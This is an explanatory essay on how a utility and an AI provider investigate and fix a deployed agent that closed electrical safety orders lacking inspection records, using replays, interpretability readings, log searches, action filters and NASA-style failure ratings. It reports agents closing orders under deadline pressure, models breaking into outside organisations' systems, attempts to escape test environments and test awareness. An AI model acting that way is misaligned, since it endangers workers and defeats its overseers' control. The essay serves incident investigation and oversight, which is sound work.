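A provider that cannot access a deployed model can still inspect its internals if the provider has an identical copy and the customer releases the transcript. Feeding the saved tokens through the copy recreates the activations, which the provider can then read at the points where the model made decisions.

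The closest public precedent is the institute's July incident, in which Anthropic studied transcripts of sessions the institute had run. Järviniemi and colleagues report that the institute is also sharing the transcripts and relevant access with METR for an independent review.

Describing every activation would take too much compute. The autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for each one, so at 300 tokens each, describing one of the utility's 150,000-token sessions would take 45 million tokens. Describing only the last 200 tokens before each of the 13 closures, five times each, would take about 3.9 million. The provider must also already have an autoencoder for that model, since training one is a substantial project.

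If the transcript cannot leave the site, the provider could send the tool to the site. The part of the tool that writes the descriptions is about as large as the model, so the utility would need room for another 140 gigabytes and a machine able to run it. The descriptions can contain paraphrases of confidential text, so a security officer would have to review them before release.

This substitute fails in several situations:

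- If the customer has fine-tuned the model, the provider's copy will produce different activations. A tool trained on the original may also misread the altered version. The provider needs the customer's weights or LoRA file.
- If nobody saved the transcript, there is nothing to feed through the copy. A partial record is risky too, because deleting the model's reasoning or replacing names changes the activations at every later token.
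- An outside investigator without the weights depends on the provider to run the tools and choose what to report. The investigator can at least ask for the same readings on ordinary sessions, and for people who do not know which sessions failed to judge them.

Tlaie and Farrell describe an arrangement that would reduce this dependence by letting outsiders run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights. Providers worry about theft, and remote access gives attackers another way to reach the weights. Operators of some open-weight models have an easier option. Anthropic has released its code and trained autoencoders for several of these models, and anyone with the transcript can use them.

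### Four closures without reasoning

At the utility, the provider first runs an experiment that could distinguish a convenient guess from a deliberate breach. It restores the Friday line and changes the replica's database to show that no inspector has visited the substation. The agent closes the order in 2 of 60 replays, compared with 18 when the database simply has no record of a visit. In this session, at least, the agent was probably guessing that an inspection had happened.

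Four of the 13 sessions contain no reasoning just before the closure, so their transcripts cannot show whether the agent made the same guess. The provider tries inspecting the model's internals for these sessions, which is possible because its copy has the same weights, the utility has released the transcripts, and the provider has an autoencoder for this model. Two engineers read the autoencoder's descriptions without knowing how each session ended. In three of the four sessions, they find descriptions of a completed inspection whose paperwork is late. They also find this theme in 5 of the 20 ordinary sessions in which the agent left such an order open.

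This fits the explanation from the replays, but even if the theme were unrelated to closures, it would appear in at least three of the four silent sessions by chance about one time in eleven. The provider reports the result as a lead and plans to replay the four sessions with the changed database reply.

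## Correcting the deployed copies and closing the case

The provider repeats its experiments on the other 12 sessions in which the database correctly returned no inspection record, with 20 replays of each version per session. With the live prompt, the agent closes the order in 65 of 240 replays. Without the line about Friday, it closes the order in 14. With the line restored but the database returning a message that no inspector has visited, it closes the order in 10. In two of the sessions, deleting the line makes little difference, though 20 replays are too few to be sure about either.

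Most of the evidence now fits the utility's explanation that the deadline leads the agent to guess that an inspection took place when the record is missing. Before anyone relies on the agent again, the utility has to find out whether the same thing happened elsewhere, install a correction, and check that it works.

### Looking for other occurrences

People affected by a failure often do not notice it, so somebody has to search the records. When Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations' systems, it had made contact with two of them, and neither had detected the intrusion.

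Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. In September, Anthropic described a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again.

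The first search went wrong in choosing which transcripts to read, so it was sensible to begin the new one with a broad, crude scan. Finding the four known incidents again is a weak check, because a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search. A better check is to plant invented incidents of many kinds among the transcripts. If the search finds all 60 planted incidents, it probably misses fewer than 5 per cent of incidents like them.

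When customers hold the transcripts, the provider can send them a search tool instead of asking for the records. At the utility, the tool is a short database query that lists every safety order the agent closed before an inspection record existed. It covers all closures since installation, not just the 2,000 audited sessions, and it does not depend on anything the agent wrote. The utility first confirms that the query returns the 14 known closures, then sends the provider a count.

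Other customers have no work orders, so the provider needs a more general tool for them. The tool could first pick out sessions in which a lookup returned nothing or an error and the agent then did something hard to undo. A person or another model at the customer's site would read those sessions, preferably with the agent's reasoning hidden, and only the counts would leave the site. Some customers will not run the tool, so if 25 of 40 report no cases and the other 15 report nothing, the provider should record those 15 as unknown.

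The contractor's software turned a database timeout into an empty list, so the contractor needs to do its own search for any other customers with the same software, including those using other models.

### Choosing a correction

The main options differ in how quickly they take effect and in how much they depend on the diagnosis being right.

| Correction | Usual time | Best suited to | Main weakness |
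|---|---|---|---|
| Changed prompt | Hours | An unclear or harmful instruction | The model may not follow it |
| Narrower permissions | Hours or days | Acts that ordinary software can recognise and refuse | The agent may find another route |
| Filter on the agent's actions | Days or weeks | Harmful acts that no simple rule describes | It misses some harmful acts and blocks some useful ones |
| New model version | Weeks or months | A tendency that appears in many different tasks | It may bring new faults |
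| Withdrawal | Minutes, once the operator agrees | A serious fault that nobody can yet contain | People lose the agent's useful work |

The wording of a changed prompt matters. Anthropic now asks organisations that test its models to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". In its incidents, the models did have internet access, and the false claim may have led them to doubt that the systems they saw were real. Models can still disobey a clear instruction. In the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite a note telling it not to.

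A filter checks each action before it takes effect. Anthropic tested whether one from its programming product would have stopped three of its incidents. The filter would have denied 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the internal research model's. That model's session looked much like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the filter's instructions permitted. The stricter filters on Anthropic's public models flagged more than 40 per cent of turns in all three transcripts, and a single flag ends a session. The exercise's instructions also triggered these filters, so they would have stopped legitimate tests too.

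Upgrading to a new model version can reduce one risk and increase another, so each new version needs its own tests. In Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag exercise, Opus 4.7 committed a severely harmful act in 22 per cent of runs and the later Opus 4.8 did so in 39 per cent. In a separate exercise, the rate of attempts to break out of a closed test environment fell from 48 per cent with Opus 4.7 to 35 per cent with Opus 4.8. Anthropic warns against using these figures to rank models precisely.

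Withdrawal and return to service can both be partial. After its incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It then resumed most training but kept some environments paused until people had reviewed them by hand. The utility could likewise let its agent schedule crews again while people handle every safety order.

The utility chooses narrower permissions to address the closures. The database will block the closure of any safety order that has no inspection record. This works whether the agent guesses, misreads a reply or disobeys. The utility also removes the agent's permission to create inspection records or relabel a safety order as ordinary, because either would let it get around the rule. The planner rewrites the Friday line to exempt safety orders, the contractor makes its software relay database errors, and the agent gets a command for handing an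 order to a person.

### Delivery to an isolated network

The provider has no connection to the utility's network, so someone carries the correction in on a drive. The package contains the changed files, a hash of each file, tests with their expected results, and instructions for undoing the change. A new model version would be delivered the same way, with another 140 gigabytes of weights.

The provider creates a digital signature by combining the package's hash with a secret key. The utility checks the signature with a matching public key, which it should have received separately when it bought the system. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the package and that nobody has altered it since. It is not evidence that the correction works, and anyone who stole the key could sign a malicious package.

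The utility then installs the package on a spare machine inside the network and runs the tests. These should include the failed sessions, a forced database timeout, and many ordinary sessions. The ordinary sessions are needed because an agent that now hands every order to a person would pass the other tests but be useless. On a classified network the provider may never see the results, as with the Pentagon's tests of new Claude versions, so it should state in advance which results mean the customer should not proceed.

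*Guideline for Forming and Operating Failure Review Boards and Anomaly Review Boards* (Leitner, 2019), a handbook for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, recommends an approval process before anyone disturbs a critical item, for instance by sending a command to an orbiting spacecraft. At the utility, the head of maintenance would approve each stage of the installation before it began. The corrected agent would at first only propose actions, then work for one district, and finally for the whole network.

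Small stages mainly catch common new faults, since one as rare as the original closures could easily not occur in a stage of 100 sessions. Device makers should update a random sample of devices first, because a trial on only the newest ones could miss a fault on older hardware.

The utility should also keep the old model, prompt, software and settings together so that it can restore them as a set, because an old prompt with new software may be a combination that nobody has tested. The old version still has the original fault, so the new database rule should stay in place if the utility restores that version.

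None of this is possible for weights that a provider has released openly. Anyone may have downloaded them, and the provider has no list of those people and no connection to their machines. It can take down the file, publish a corrected version, and issue a warning with the faulty file's hash, but existing copies will keep working as before. People also fine-tune or compress open models and republish them under new names. These modifications change the hash, so someone using such a version may not realise that the warning applies to it. Anyone who prefers the faulty version can keep it and remove any filter that came with it.

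### Confirming that the correction works

Before an engineer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) can close a failure report, NASA's *Problem/Failure Report Independent Review/Approval* requires that the correction address both the analysis and the problem, and that the item pass the test it failed. A single pass is convincing evidence of a fix for a part that failed every time, but weak evidence for an agent that failed in 0.7 per cent of sessions.

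Suppose the utility wants to show that the rate is now below 0.1 per cent, or one session in 1,000. By the rule of three, it needs 3 / 0.001 = 3,000 sessions without a failure to be 95 per cent confident.

If 2,000 sessions take three months, this takes four and a half months. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,740 sessions.

The utility has to count the improper closures that the agent attempts. The database now rejects all of them, so the work orders would look clean even if the agent were still misbehaving. The database should log each rejection, and each one counts as a failure of the agent even though no harm followed.

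Testing the risky situation directly gives an answer sooner. An overdue safety order with no record came up 33 times in the 2,000 audited sessions, or in about 1.65 per cent, so 3,000 sessions would include about 50 such orders. If the agent tries to close none of the 50, its failure rate in that situation is probably below 6 per cent, and 6 per cent of 1.65 per cent is about 0.1 per cent of all sessions. Fifty different cases on a replica are therefore roughly as informative about this failure as 3,000 ordinary sessions, as long as such orders do not become more common. These cases do not test for failures in other situations, so the utility should still count its live sessions.

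Live sessions also matter because a model may recognise a replica as a test. When Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked test awareness to a specific choice by the model in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little idea of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

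Watching the model's reasoning after the correction may not show whether it worked either. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The log of refused closures, by contrast, records what the agent tried to do, regardless of what it wrote.

### Why a successful fix may leave the cause in place

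A correction can remove a symptom without touching its cause. The database rule would stop the closures even if the whole diagnosis were wrong.

A fix can also appear to work because something else changed at the same time. Suppose the utility changes the Friday line in the same week that its inspectors catch up on their paperwork. Missing records become rare, so the improper attempts would have stopped anyway. The package also makes several changes at once, so the provider cannot tell from its success which of them mattered. The provider can find out on the replica by making each change separately and then reversing it. If the attempts return whenever the old line is restored and stop whenever it is removed, coincidence is a poor explanation.

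Even then, the line is only part of the cause, because the closures also depended on a missing record and the agent's readiness to guess. The utility has dealt with the deadline, but another kind of pressure might lead the agent to guess in a different task, for example by assuming that a crew has disconnected a cable because crews usually do. Only a change to the model would address that, and the provider would need to test the change on many tasks besides work orders.

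### How JPL rates the doubt that remains

Spacecraft engineers often have to close a case without being certain of the cause, because a launch date is approaching or the hardware is in orbit. Leitner acknowledges that with so little access it may be very difficult to narrow a problem to one explanation. JPL therefore gives each problem two ratings, which NASA's *Risk Rating of Problem/Failure Reports* describes.

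The first rating is for the effect the failure would have in flight, which can be 1 (negligible), 2 (significant) or 3 (major). Engineers ignore backup systems when they choose this rating, so a backup cannot make a serious failure look minor. The second rating is for how well they understand the cause and how much they trust the correction.

| Rating | Cause | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known | Effective, and engineers have verified it |
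| 2 | Not known with confidence | Considered effective against the observed symptom |
| 3 | Known | Doubts remain, or it treats only the symptom |
| 4 | Not known with confidence | Uncertain |

A report with an effect of 2 or 3 and a second rating of 3 or 4 becomes a "Red Flag". It must include the project's reasons for accepting the remaining risk, and the project manager must sign it. Fewer than 5 per cent of reports become Red Flags, so managers can give each one proper attention. Engineers also rate any report that has been open for 60 days. The same rule would be useful when an AI investigation stalls because a customer won't release its records.

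Someone who did not make the repair should set its final risk rating. On one mission, independent reviewers changed the risk ratings of 25 per cent of the contractors' reports, and about a quarter of those changes involved significant or Red Flag problems.

On JPL's scale, an unknown cause does not raise a red flag if engineers trust the correction. In Goddard's stricter handbook, Leitner gives a red flag to any problem whose root cause engineers cannot determine or correct, and to any failure they cannot verify or reproduce. The utility's closures would get a 3 for effect on JPL's scale, since an unsound earthing connection can kill someone, and arguably a 2 for cause and correction, since the database rule stops the symptom. They would therefore get no red flag from JPL, but they would get one under Goddard's definition because nobody has corrected the agent's readiness to guess. Goddard's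 rule suits language models better, since one tendency can produce different symptoms in different tasks.

### A form for AI findings

These ratings apply to a whole problem, but an AI investigation usually produces several findings, some much better supported than others. In July, for example, Anthropic presented as fact its inference about what Mythos 5 believed, and was cautiously optimistic because it had once seen its research model stop an attack.

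A report could prevent this by giving each finding one of four grades:

| Grade | Evidence required | Finding at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | A record from the time, preferably with a second record that agrees | The agent closed 14 safety orders that had no inspection record |
| Reproduced | The same act in a replica, with the number of runs and the starting point | The agent closed the order in 18 of 60 replays of one session |
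| Shown to be causal | A change in the rate when investigators alter one thing, a control edit without that effect, and similar results in other sessions | The Friday line made closures more likely |
| Only inferred | Agreement with the other evidence, but no direct test | The agent assumed that the inspection had taken place and the record was late |

Not every finding has to move up through the grades. An investigator may observe an act that nobody can reproduce, and a finding about what a model "assumed" may never be more than an inference. Each entry should also include the model version, the settings, and what result would change the grade.

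The rest of the form can follow Goddard's spacecraft form, reproduced in NASA's *Pre-Flight Problem/Failure Reporting Procedures* (1996). It has spaces for the cause, the correction, other units that need the same correction, the retest and whether the item is fit for its original use. If the cause is still unknown, Leitner wants the report to state this plainly, summarise the work done and list the remaining explanations. Leitner also advises the chair to invite dissenting views and consider attaching them to the report. Reports on AI investigations need room for dissent too, since Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what their evidence meant.

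The head of maintenance signs a red flag on the utility's form for the agent's readiness to guess and approves the agent for scheduling and ordinary orders. People will close the safety orders until the agent has completed 3,000 sessions without a refused attempt. The two sessions in which deleting the Friday line made little difference stay on the form as unexplained, with the provider's name beside them and a date for the next set of replays.
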